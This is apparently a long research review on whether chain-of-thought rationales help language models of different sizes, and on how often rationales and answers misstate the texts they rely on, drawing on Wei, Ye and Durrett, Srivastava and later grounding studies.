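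Wei, Tay and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. For six tasks that looked emergent in LaMDA, they measured the *cross-entropy loss*, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was no better than guessing. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, since the small models were improving even though their accuracy did not show it. But the jump in performance remained in three text-generation tasks when Wei, Tay and colleagues used scores that give credit for partly correct answers. It also appeared in multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

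*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests models at intermediate stages of training on two sets of exam questions. It scores them by accuracy and by two continuous measures, the probability the model gives to the correct choice and the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probability for each choice and the ideal value of 1 or 0, summed over the choices and averaged over the questions. All three scores start to improve only once the *pre-training loss*, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text, falls below a certain level. The paper therefore defines emergence by loss instead of size. This makes a fixed parameter threshold less plausible, because a small model that trains on more or better text can reach a lower loss.

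*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows it growing continuously. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a score's meaning relative to a relevant baseline also matters.

The metric objection is a good reason to doubt that the benefit of rationales appears suddenly, but it doesn't show that the small models of 2022 benefited. The relevant baseline is the same model answering without a rationale. Wei and colleagues scored both prompts by the final answer, and the small models got fewer answers right with rationales than without. Giving credit for correct steps would not help the comparison, because a bare answer has no steps to mark.

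The scoring software could be a bigger problem than the metric. For *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025), people graded the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to 100 GSM8K problems. They gave it 81, while a widely used evaluation program gave it 22. On 100 easy science questions, they gave it 93 and an automatic parser gave it 3. The small models of 2022 had trouble producing readable answers, so rationales probably lowered their scores partly by disrupting the answer format. But formatting alone is unlikely to explain their low GSM8K scores, given how illogical Wei and colleagues found their rationales.

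### What a 20-billion-parameter model could do

Wang and colleagues offered further evidence that the method needs a very large model. They prompted GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, to write a rationale and then an answer. For comparison, they cited scores for GPT-3 and reported their own for T5-Base, fine-tuned to answer without rationales. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

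| Model | Parameters | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, prompted with rationales | 20 billion | 38.41 | 55.31 |
| GPT-3, prompted with rationales | 175 billion | 73.50 | 66.53 |
| T5-Base, fine-tuned without rationales | 220 million | 58.68 | 58.12 |

GPT-NeoX did far worse than GPT-3, and also worse than a fine-tuned model about a hundredth of its size. On StrategyQA it was only five points above guessing. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that prompted self-rationalisation needs very large models. (They credit both GPT-3 figures to Wei and colleagues, whose own table gives 65.4 for StrategyQA.)

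The comparison doesn't include GPT-NeoX's scores without rationales, so it can't show whether writing rationales helps the model. GPT-NeoX may know less than GPT-3, in which case it would have scored lower with any prompt.

Wei and colleagues did make that comparison on CommonsenseQA, and their results show the opposite. With rationales, UL2, which is the same size as GPT-NeoX, rose from 34.2% to 51.4%, while GPT-3 175B fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. So the 73.50% that Wang and colleagues cite as evidence for large models is six points below GPT-3's score without rationales. On StrategyQA, rationales lowered UL2's score by about six points and barely changed GPT-3's.

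UL2 also beat GPT-NeoX on CommonsenseQA by 13 points with the same number of parameters, so something other than size made a considerable difference. The same is probably true of GPT-3, since Wei and colleagues used a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The figures show that GPT-NeoX was a poor choice for anyone who wanted accurate answers from prompting alone, but not that its size was the reason.

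GPT-3's drop in accuracy on CommonsenseQA is one of several results showing that size was not sufficient. With rationales, LaMDA 137B fell from 25.5% to 20.6% on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra problems where guessing would score 20%. GPT-3 175B fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on single-operation problems. Wei and colleagues found that rationales help most when a task needs several steps and increasing model size has done little to improve results with ordinary prompts. A large model that can already answer directly has little to gain from a rationale and can still make a mistake while writing one.

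### Plausibility and size

Rationales can also help the people who read them, and larger models might write better explanations even where these don't improve accuracy. Marasović and colleagues tested this on four tasks: e-SNLI; ECQA, which pairs CommonsenseQA questions with newer human explanations; ComVE, in which the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences; and SBIC, in which it says whether a social media post is offensive.

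They fine-tuned models of 200 million, 770 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 48 examples per task. All were versions of T5, and for three of the tasks they used a version with additional training in answering questions. For GPT-3, they put 28 to 45 of the same examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Three annotators rated 360 explanations for each model and task. "3B" in the table is the largest fine-tuned model.

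| Task | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, GPT-3 | Plausibility, 3B | Plausibility, GPT-3 | Plausibility, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 87.4 | 65.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 65.9 | 60.6 | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 89.0 | 74.0 | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 71.7 | 74.2 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 78.5 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 50.6 | 76.3 |

GPT-3's explanations were more plausible on average, but the small model was more accurate on every task except SBIC. A user who chose between the two by their explanations would therefore tend to pick the less accurate model.

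GPT-3's lead in plausibility is also uneven. On e-SNLI it is less than one point, well within the margin of error. On ECQA it is almost eleven points, but the annotators barely agreed about GPT-3's explanations there. SBIC inflates both models' scores because half of the rated posts are inoffensive, and the expected explanation for all of these is the same stock sentence saying that the post does not imply anything offensive. Both models learned the sentence and scored over 90 for it. On offensive posts, where the model has to explain what is wrong, the small model scored 33.8, GPT-3 52.6 and people 64.9.

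Marasović and colleagues had annotators rate explanations only for questions that each model had answered correctly. This is reasonable, since a wrong answer has no good justification, but it means that the two models were rated on partly different questions. GPT-3 answered fewer questions correctly, and these may have been easier to explain. The ratings also leave out explanations of wrong answers, which are the ones users most need to be wary of.

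Among the fine-tuned models, average plausibility rose from 28.5 at 200 million parameters to 37.6 at 770 million and 43.4 at 2.8 billion. GPT-3 is about 60 times larger than the largest of these but scored only seven points higher. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3 got its examples in a prompt while the others were trained on them, and it includes no model between 2.8 and 175 billion parameters. Still, the scores look more like slow improvement with size than like an ability that appears at 100 billion. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored 26 points below human explanations.

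### Small models since 2022

Srivastava and colleagues tested 72 small models from six families. They count a model as small if it has at most about 30 billion parameters, or if it is a larger model compressed to run on similar computing resources. These are some of their results, in percent. In the sorting tasks, the model has to put 8, 16 or 32 random numbers in order, and it gets no credit for a partly sorted list.

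| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 46.8 | 46.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 70.0 | 71.9 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 84.7 | 76.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 91.8 | 82.7 | 57.7 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 billion | 54.8 | 69.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 83.5 | 74.3 | 60.1 |

The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, solved 46.8% of GSM8K, almost the same as the 46.9% that GPT-3 reached with rationales in 2022 with 350 times as many parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter version beat PaLM 540B. Srivastava and colleagues scored the GSM8K answers differently, using GPT-4-Turbo as the grader, but it agreed with human graders on at least 99 of 100 problems for each of two models. A more serious concern is that GSM8K is public, so the newer models may have seen its problems in training. Srivastava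 and colleagues therefore added the sorting tasks, which use random numbers. The smallest model almost always failed these, which suggests that its GSM8K score overstates how well it reasons in general. The larger Qwen2.5 models sorted much better, so their abilities are harder to explain by memorisation.

Better training accounts for much of the change. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B have nearly the same number of parameters but differ by 37 points on GSM8K. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this mainly to Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens of training text, followed by fine-tuning and several stages of reinforcement learning. They did not retrain the models to separate these factors, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

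Another route is *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. DeepSeek used R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to train models of between 1.5 and 70 billion. The resulting system can run without a very large model, but its developers still need one to build it. Distillation also depends on the teacher. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had trained T5-Base on the rationales and answers of GPT-NeoX. When the student wrote its rationale before its answer, it scored 52.0% on CommonsenseQA, well above its teacher's 38.4% but below the 58.7% that T5-Base reached with ordinary fine-tuning, without rationales.

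These scores show that small models can now solve the problems, but not that rationales help them. Srivastava and colleagues compared five kinds of prompt on GSM8K and found that a bare question usually did at least as well as worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning. They suggest that recent training has already taught the models to reason without a special prompt. A model given a bare question may therefore write a rationale anyway, so its score no longer measures what it can do without one. The previous section gives clearer evidence that rationales help small models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has less than a tenth of the supposedly necessary parameters, solved considerably more of GSM8K when Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to the bare question and changed nothing else.

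However, developers had already trained that model extensively to follow instructions, so it is a different kind of small model from LaMDA 8B. The newer results show that the threshold depended on the training methods of the time, but they do not prove that a better prompt could have helped the small models of 2022.

More parameters still help within a model family, as the Qwen2.5 scores show. Srivastava and colleagues also report that a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B, with some of its parameters removed, solved 51.9% of GSM8K, compared with 83.5% for the full model.

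Most of these tests score only the final answer, so a small model's high score on GSM8K is weak evidence about the quality of its rationales. Srivastava and colleagues also used two benchmarks in which a model judges the individual steps of a solution, and they report that Qwen2.5-32B rivals GPT-4-Turbo at this. But finding a mistake in a given solution is a different task from writing a rationale without mistakes.

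## The 2022 evidence that rationales contradict the text they explain

Ye and Durrett (2022) scored the final answers and also checked the rationales against the text they explained. They first circulated the study as *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-Shot In-Context Learning*, with results for one model, and later extended it to four.

On the simplest set of questions, almost half of InstructGPT's rationales misstated the text when the model gave its answer before the rationale. These false rationales nearly always supported the answer, so a reader would usually have had to check the text to notice the errors.

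### The models and the questions

Two of the models, Meta's OPT-175B and OpenAI's GPT-3, have 175 billion parameters each and were not specifically trained to follow instructions. The other two, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002, are versions of GPT-3 trained to do so.

Each model answered 250 questions from each of three sets: a synthetic set made by Ye and Durrett, the harder version of HotpotQA, and e-SNLI. A full round of tests on one OpenAI model already cost about $1,200, so larger sets would have been expensive. The models answered with no rationale, with a rationale before the answer, and with a rationale after it. The prompts contained roughly as many worked examples as would fit: 16 for the synthetic set, 6 for HotpotQA and 32 for e-SNLI. Results vary with the choice of examples, so Ye and Durrett averaged accuracy over five random selections.

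Each text in the synthetic set has eight short sentences, which form four pairs. In one case the pairs are these, although the text gives the sentences in mixed order:

| Who does what | The other person's profession |
|---|---|
| Jason helps Christopher | Christopher is a typist |
| Kevin helps Stephanie | Stephanie is a tailor |
| James punches Jonathan | Jonathan is a tailor |
| Richard punches Daniel | Daniel is a typist |

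The question is "Who punches a typist?" Two people punch somebody and two people are typists, but only Richard punches a typist. The model replied, "Because Jonathan is a typist and James punches Jonathan, the answer is James."

The rationale correctly says that James punches Jonathan, but its claim that Jonathan is a typist contradicts the sentence "Jonathan is a tailor". The wrong answer, "James", follows from these two claims, so the rationale is consistent but ungrounded. Had the model copied Jonathan's profession correctly, the rationale would have shown that James punches a tailor, which doesn't support the answer "James".

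Each action and each profession appears twice so that a model cannot find the answer by looking for only one of them. A model that finds the people who punch somebody and picks one at random will be right half the time.

Ye and Durrett used a program to judge these rationales. The program counts a rationale as grounded if both of its statements appear word for word in the text. It counts a rationale as consistent if its statements are about the same person, match the action and profession in the question, and lead to the name the model gave. This check is objective, and it works because the models nearly always followed the sentence pattern in the examples. But it would reject a correct paraphrase such as "Daniel works as a typist". It also counts a statement as ungrounded whether the text contradicts it or just doesn't support it.

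Ye and Durrett judged the HotpotQA rationales by hand. They did the same for the answers, because automatic scoring can reject "United States" when the official answer is "US". To check their agreement, they both judged 100 answers and 100 rationales. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 for whether the answer was right and 0.85 for whether the rationale was grounded. For e-SNLI, they judged only consistency.

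The HotpotQA questions are not a representative sample, because Ye and Durrett selected them to be challenging. They first ran GPT-3 without rationales on 1,000 questions, then randomly chose 125 it had answered correctly and 125 it had not. The share of wrong answers is presumably higher than in an ordinary sample. Ungrounded rationales mostly accompany wrong answers, so they are probably overrepresented too.

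### Accuracy with and without rationales

These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | Model | No rationale | Rationale first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | OPT-175B | 40.5 | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Synthetic | GPT-3 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 51.3 |
| Synthetic | InstructGPT | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| Synthetic | text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| HotpotQA | OPT-175B | 49.7 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
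| HotpotQA | GPT-3 | 49.1 | 54.1 | 48.7 |
| HotpotQA | InstructGPT | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
| HotpotQA | text-davinci-002 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| e-SNLI | OPT-175B | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| e-SNLI | GPT-3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| e-SNLI | InstructGPT | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| e-SNLI | text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Putting the rationale before the answer raised the first three models' accuracy in four of nine comparisons and lowered it in five. The gains were at most five points, while OPT fell from 40.5% to 29.6% on the synthetic set and InstructGPT lost 15 points on e-SNLI. The gains were also not much bigger than the effect of choosing different examples. InstructGPT's 58.2% on HotpotQA, for instance, has a standard deviation of 4.1 points across the five selections of examples.

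GPT-3's scores on the synthetic set are close to the 50% that a model would get by finding the right action and guessing, so it may have been unable to combine the two facts, with or without a rationale. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the worked rationales did not significantly improve the results of GPT-3 or InstructGPT.

Ye and Durrett suggest that the type of task explains the contrast with the large gains Wei and colleagues had reported. Those gains came mostly from problems that resemble running a program, such as arithmetic, whereas these questions require reasoning about a supplied text. This is plausible, but the benefit evidently depended on the model as well, because text-davinci-002 gained on all three sets when it wrote the rationale first, and its accuracy on the synthetic set rose by 15 points.

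Wang, Wei and colleagues responded to the accuracy finding by sampling many rationales for each question and taking a vote over the answers. They found the same problem in PaLM 540B, whose accuracy on e-SNLI fell from 85.8% without rationales to 81.0% with one, but rose to 88.4% with voting. On RTE, another dataset for testing whether one text entails another, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 79.1% with one rationale and rose to 86.3% with voting. So a single rationale can reduce accuracy even when voting over many rationales from the same model improves it. The comparison favours voting, though, because the model gets many attempts at each question with voting and only one without rationales. The results also do not show whether the rationales behind the winning answers agreed with the text.

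The wording of the worked rationales may be another reason for the poor results. *Effective Use of Explanations in Few-Shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye, 2023) reports that accuracy varies widely with the wording and that rationales by crowd workers are often not the best choice. To find better ones, its method has the model write new rationales for each worked example and keeps those that lead to the right answer. It then tests different combinations on unlabelled questions, using a majority vote in place of the correct answers. The method selects rationales for their effect on accuracy and doesn't check whether they are true, so it could keep a false one that led to the right answer.

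### The trade-off between grounding and consistency

Ye and Durrett judged the rationales from one selection of worked examples per setting. On the synthetic set, these percentages of the OpenAI models' rationales were grounded and consistent:

| Model | Order | Grounded | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Rationale first | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-3 | Answer first | 52.4 | 83.2 |
| InstructGPT | Rationale first | 72.8 | 64.8 |
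| InstructGPT | Answer first | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | Rationale first | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | Answer first | 83.2 | 96.4 |

All three models wrote more grounded but less consistent rationales when the rationale came first. The structure of the questions partly explains this. Only one pair of sentences in each text links the right action to the right profession, so an answer must be correct if its rationale consists of two sentences from the text that together support it. A rationale for a wrong answer must therefore be ungrounded, inconsistent or both.

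When InstructGPT answered before writing a rationale, it got about 45% of the questions wrong. For those questions, it nearly always wrote a rationale that supported the wrong answer, so the rationale had to misstate the text. When it wrote the rationale first, there was no earlier answer to support, and it more often copied two true sentences that did not fit together.

Two model-generated rationales that Ye and Durrett print for the same question show both failures. In the text, Angela helps Jessica, who is a farmer, and Christopher helps Kelly, who is a chef. The question is who helps a farmer, and both rationales accompany the wrong answer, "Christopher". The first rationale is that Jessica is a farmer and Christopher helps Kelly. Both statements are true, but they concern different people, so the rationale is grounded but inconsistent. The second includes the false statement that Kelly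 is a farmer, which would support the answer if it were true, so that rationale is consistent but ungrounded.

Even the order of the two statements affects which failure is more common. In the prompts behind the table, the worked rationales gave the profession first, as in "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle". Ye and Durrett also tried giving the action first, which they thought might be easier for the model to follow. With the rationale before the answer, this had the following effect:

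| Model | Statement that comes first | Accuracy | Grounded | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Profession | 58.5 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| InstructGPT | Action | 50.6 | 53.6 | 97.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | Profession | 86.9 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | Action | 75.3 | 79.6 | 100.0 |

Putting the action before the profession made almost all of the rationales consistent, but many more of them misstated the text, and accuracy fell. This is possibly because a model that starts with the action has to choose between two people before it states the profession. If it starts with "James punches Jonathan", it can only complete a consistent rationale by giving Jonathan the wrong profession. Whatever the cause, how often a model misstates a text depends on the prompt, even on the order of two clauses.

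When InstructGPT gave the rationale before the answer on HotpotQA, 79.6% of its rationales were grounded and 91.2% were consistent. When it gave the answer first, both figures fell, to 69.2% and 82.0%, so the trade-off from the synthetic set did not recur.

In one HotpotQA question, the model has to give the nationality of Yelena Yemchuk, the photographer who made the artwork for a song. The text says she is Ukrainian, but a decoy paragraph describes another photographer as Croatian. The model writes that Yemchuk is Croatian and answers "Croatian". As with Jonathan, it applies one person's description to someone else, and its answer follows from that mistake.

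Another question is where Mike DiNunno's basketball team is based. The model answers "Cheshire Phoenix", the team's name, and then explains correctly that the Cheshire Phoenix is based in Ellesmere Port. The rationale contains the right answer, but by then the model can't change the one it gave. Such errors may partly explain why consistency was lower when the answer came before the rationale.

In the early version of the study, 98.8% of InstructGPT's answer-first rationales on e-SNLI were consistent, meaning that they supported the model's answer. But a rationale can do this by simply repeating the answer. In one example, the text described a dog running on grass, and a model had to judge the statement that a dog is playing outside. It said this was true, because "a dog playing outside implies that the dog is playing outside". This rationale supports the answer but ignores the text. The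 official label was "neutral", since the dog might be running for some other reason.

Of the three OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 wrote the most reliable rationales on the synthetic set. When it gave the rationale before the answer, 8.4% of its rationales misstated the text, compared with 27.2% of InstructGPT's. Because the rate differs this much between models, the 2022 percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. Researchers also can't repeat the original tests on OpenAI's service. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, the company scheduled the original GPT-3, InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) and text-davinci-002 for withdrawal on 4 January 2024.

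### Ungrounded rationales as a warning sign

False rationales can still be useful, because they tend to accompany wrong answers. The percentages that Ye and Durrett report for InstructGPT imply these numbers of questions, out of 250 in each set:

| Answer and rationale | Synthetic, answer first | HotpotQA, rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, grounded rationale | 120 | 152 |
| Right answer, ungrounded rationale | 17 | 3 |
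| Wrong answer, grounded rationale | 9 | 47 |
| Wrong answer, ungrounded rationale | 104 | 48 |

On the synthetic set, 104 of the 121 ungrounded rationales (86%) came with a wrong answer, compared with 9 of the 129 grounded ones (7%). Much of this connection comes from the design of the questions, because a rationale that is both consistent and grounded guarantees a right answer on these questions, and nearly all the rationales were consistent.

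HotpotQA is a better test because its texts are less artificial and a right answer isn't guaranteed in the same way. An ungrounded rationale was an even stronger sign of a wrong answer there, as 48 out of 51 came with one. But a grounded rationale was much less reassuring, because 47 of the 95 wrong answers had a rationale that agreed with the text. Checking only for misstatements would have missed about half of the errors.

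Only 22 of the HotpotQA rationales were inconsistent with their answers, so checking consistency as well as accuracy to the text would still have missed at least 25 wrong answers. A rationale can quote the text correctly and support its answer, yet leave out something the question requires.

The same people judged both the answers and the rationales. If they knew an answer was wrong, they may have looked harder for a mistake in its rationale, which would make the connection look somewhat stronger than it is. The synthetic results do not have this problem because a program judged them.

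Ye and Durrett warn that the false rationales are grammatical and look convincing, so they may persuade users to accept wrong answers.

### Rejecting and recalibrating answers

On the synthetic set, software can compare the rationales with the text. Ye and Durrett took InstructGPT's five most likely answers, each with its rationale, and accepted the most likely one whose rationale contained two statements that both appeared in the text. According to Ye, this raised accuracy from 54% to 74% when the model gave its answer before its rationale, without any change to the model.

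In the early version of the study, where the worked rationales gave the action first, the same procedure reached 84.2%. This was probably because nearly all of those rationales supported their answers, so a grounded rationale almost always came with a right answer. With the profession first, a wrong answer can pass the check if its rationale is two true but unconnected sentences.

For comparison, Ye and Durrett fine-tuned two smaller models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on 16 examples, and neither reached 50%. RoBERTa needed about 500 examples to get close to 100%. The rejection procedure therefore makes good use of very few examples. But it relies on questions so regular that a short program could answer them directly by finding the person who performs the action on someone with the right profession. The procedure shows that false rationales contain usable information, but it isn't practical for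 ordinary text.

For the other two sets, Ye and Durrett replaced exact matching with a rough score based on shared words. On HotpotQA, they divided the rationale into sentences and compared each sentence E with every paragraph P of the text:

V(E) = max over P of (number of words in E that also occur in P) / (number of words in E)

A rationale's score is the lowest score of any of its sentences, since one false sentence makes the whole rationale ungrounded. On e-SNLI, the score is the share of words in the rationale that also occur in the premise.

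Sharing words with the source text is weak evidence that a sentence is true, as Ye and Durrett acknowledge. Five of the six words in "Yelena Yemchuk is a Croatian photographer" occur in the paragraph about her, so the sentence scores 5/6, or 0.83, even though the missing word, "Croatian", makes it false. The true sentence "Crestfallen's artwork is done by Yelena Yemchuk" also scores below 1, because the text never uses the word "done".

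A small additional model, called a *calibrator*, then combines this score with the language model's own probabilities:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

For e-SNLI, p is a list of the three probabilities that the language model gives to entailment, contradiction and neutral. The rationale's score is v, and [p; v] is the list of all four numbers. The calibrator multiplies these by the weights in W and adds the constants in b to get a new number for each label, and the softmax function turns the three results into probabilities. Training changes only W and b, not the language model, and uses extra examples that have correct labels but no human-written rationales.

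The calibrator can change the answer on e-SNLI, because a different label may end up with the highest probability. InstructGPT's accuracy with the answer first was 59.4% before calibration. To find out how much the rationales contributed, Ye and Durrett also trained a calibrator on the probabilities alone:

| Labelled examples | Probabilities only | Probabilities and rationale score |
|---|---|---|
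| 32 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| 64 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| 96 | 65.4 | 67.6 |
| 128 | 65.4 | 68.5 |

With 128 examples, the full calibrator improved accuracy by 9.1 points, 6.0 from the probabilities alone and 3.1 from adding the rationale score. With only 32 examples, the rationale score added nothing. It's also unclear what the score measures on e-SNLI, where Ye and Durrett themselves say the idea of grounding hardly applies. People may use more words from the premise when they explain some labels than others. The score could then improve accuracy by indicating the label, without measuring how good the rationale is.

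On HotpotQA, the calibrator adjusts only the model's confidence in its answers, not the answers themselves. This is useful if the system may decline to answer when its confidence is low. Ye and Durrett ranked the answers by confidence and calculated how accuracy changed as the share of questions answered grew, starting with the most confident answers. The area under the resulting curve is larger when correct answers rank near the top.

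InstructGPT scored 59.6 on this measure without rationales and 64.4 with the rationale before the answer. The calibrator raised the latter score to 67.2 with 32 labelled examples and 68.8 with 64. With the answer first, it raised the score from 58.4 to 62.6. These improvements are modest, with standard deviations of around three points. A better test of whether the text supports a rationale might raise scores further, and Ye and Durrett suggest using a language model to judge this.

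### Why a false rationale can still be faithful

As in the example of Ada and the museum, a rationale that misstates the text may still be faithful. The model may really have mixed up the professions and chosen James for that reason. That would be an easy mistake, since the sentence before "Jonathan is a tailor" says that Daniel is a typist.

Alternatively, the model may have picked James because he punches somebody, ignored the professions, and written "typist" because the question contained that word. The rationale would then be unfaithful as well as ungrounded. The reply would be the same in both cases, so comparing it with the text can't distinguish them.

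In all four ungrounded synthetic examples that Ye and Durrett print, the model names somebody who really does perform the action in the question, but gives the other person the wrong profession. The model may be finding the action, guessing between two people and making up the rest, which would also fit GPT-3's accuracy of about 50%. But four selected examples can't establish this, and a model that confuses professions would produce similar errors.

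Changing the question would be more informative. If the question about the same text were "Who punches a tailor?", the right answer would be James. A model that treated Jonathan as a typist should not give that answer. If it answers "James" to both questions, but describes Jonathan as a typist for one and a tailor for the other, then his profession probably did not determine either answer.

In one example, the model answers that Tiffany calls a governor, "because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas", but the text describes Nicholas as a musician. The model wrote its answer before the rationale, so the written claim about Nicholas could not have influenced the answer. This narrows the possible explanations only slightly, because the model may have confused the professions while computing the answer and then faithfully repeated the confusion in the rationale.

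Ye and Durrett argue that their consistency results show that the model's internal reasoning does not always match its explanations, but this is too strong as a general inference. One HotpotQA question asks whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. The model correctly writes that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, and then answers "Atzerodt". It may have ignored the dates, which would make the rationale unfaithful. But it may instead have used them and compared them wrongly, for example by taking the later year to mean the older man. In that case, the rationale would accurately report the model's reasoning but omit the faulty step.

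## How well later models keep to the text

The models that Ye and Durrett tested are long out of date, but newer ones still misstate the documents they work from. In 2025 tests that required models to keep to a supplied text, most published error rates were between 3% and 21%. The rate depends at least as much on the test as on the model. Training models to reason at length has not reliably lowered the error rate.

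Most of these tests score summaries or short answers, not rationales. A model that misreports an article when summarising it can presumably also misreport it when giving reasons, but not necessarily as often.

### Stored knowledge against the passage

A passage can contradict what a model learned in training. Suppose a model has learned that most people in the village of Kodimunai make their living from fishing. Its prompt contains a passage that describes them as working in IT, medicine and engineering, and an instruction to use only the passage. If the model answers "fishing", it has relied on its training instead of the passage. A rationale for that answer has to ignore or misstate the passage.

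Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, isolated this effect by changing the passage and keeping the question the same. They first asked each model every question in several wordings and kept only those it answered consistently. They then gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, one that contradicted it plausibly, or one that contradicted it implausibly. One implausible passage explains the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, as the result of a dance party. These are the percentages of correct answers when the instructions told the model to rely only on the passage:

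| Model | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |

All five models did worse when the passage contradicted them. So did GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, which scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Sun and colleagues call this the largest drop of any model they tested, but their figures show larger drops for Qwen2.5-7B (36 points) and Qwen2.5-14B (46 points). The experiment therefore shows that a much stronger model still has the problem, but not that the problem is worse in stronger models.

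The models could usually find the relevant text. Contradictions did little harm when the models only had to copy the sentence that answered the question, but did more when they had to use that sentence to choose an answer. Sun and colleagues scored only the choice, so their figures don't show how many of the explanations misstated the passage.

Earlier studies of the same conflict seem to disagree. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when the researchers swapped a name in the passage. Xie and colleagues later found that models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was fluent and written to support the new answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. This makes sense, because a swapped name may leave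 the rest of the passage pointing to the old answer. But plausibility alone doesn't predict whether a model will follow a passage, since Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B followed the implausible passages more often than the plausible ones, while both Qwen models did the reverse.

This failure is easy to miss with ordinary documents because the text usually agrees with the model's stored knowledge, so a model can answer correctly without using the document. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) therefore scores a model's accuracy with the original document separately from its response when the researchers change the evidence that decides the answer.

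### Wrong names, distractions and missed details

A model can also attach a detail to the wrong person, as InstructGPT did when it described Jonathan as a typist. Ye and Durrett's synthetic questions isolate this error fairly well, because the model has no stored knowledge about the invented people and the texts are too short for length to be the problem. Later models make similar mistakes in ordinary text. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined summaries by the more capable models in its tests and found that wrong entities and wrong predicates were common sources of error. It did not test what caused these errors.

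Irrelevant sentences can mislead a model too, as the library's opening hours might in the example of Ada and the museum. To measure this effect, researchers can remove everything except the evidence and see whether the model does better. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, did so with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They took 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the evidence for the right label:

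- **MultiRC** has questions about short paragraphs.
- **SciFact** asks whether a research abstract supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither.
- **WikiAttack** asks whether a comment on Wikipedia contains a personal attack.
- **Evidence Inference** asks which of two medical treatments did better according to a scientific article.
- **HealthFC** asks whether a medical document supports a health claim.

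In one condition, the prompt contained the document and identified the marked evidence, and in another it contained only the evidence. On Evidence Inference, removing the rest of the article raised GPT-4's accuracy from 90.7% to 92.0% and Gemini's from 88.0% to 89.3%, which is only four more correct answers out of 300 for each. On MultiRC and SciFact, it lowered both models' accuracy by four to nine points, so the surrounding text helped more than it distracted. GPT-4 gained ten points on WikiAttack, but this result is hard to trust. People marked evidence only in comments that contained an attack, so the prompt for a harmless comment presumably had a blank in place of the evidence, which gives the answer away.

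Models also overlook evidence in the text. One SciFact claim is that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells. A sentence in the abstract says that such cells can look and behave very differently, but GPT-4 replied that the abstract had no information on the claim. When Elbakian and Carton showed it only that sentence, it correctly answered that the sentence contradicted the claim.

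This matters most in long documents. HealthFC is one of two datasets with texts so long that Elbakian and Carton had to use the GPT-4 Turbo variant. The model's accuracy on HealthFC was 78.3% when it had to find the evidence before answering and 94.7% when the prompt pointed the evidence out. The document was the same in both conditions, so the model could evidently interpret the evidence but often failed to find it. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 81.9% to 85.7%, so this weakness varies a good deal between models.

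### Wrong evidence and wrong labels

Elbakian and Carton also asked whether bad evidence accompanies bad answers, as it had in 2022. Their models had to quote the document instead of explaining in their own words. A reader can easily check an exact quotation, which can't misstate the text but can be irrelevant.

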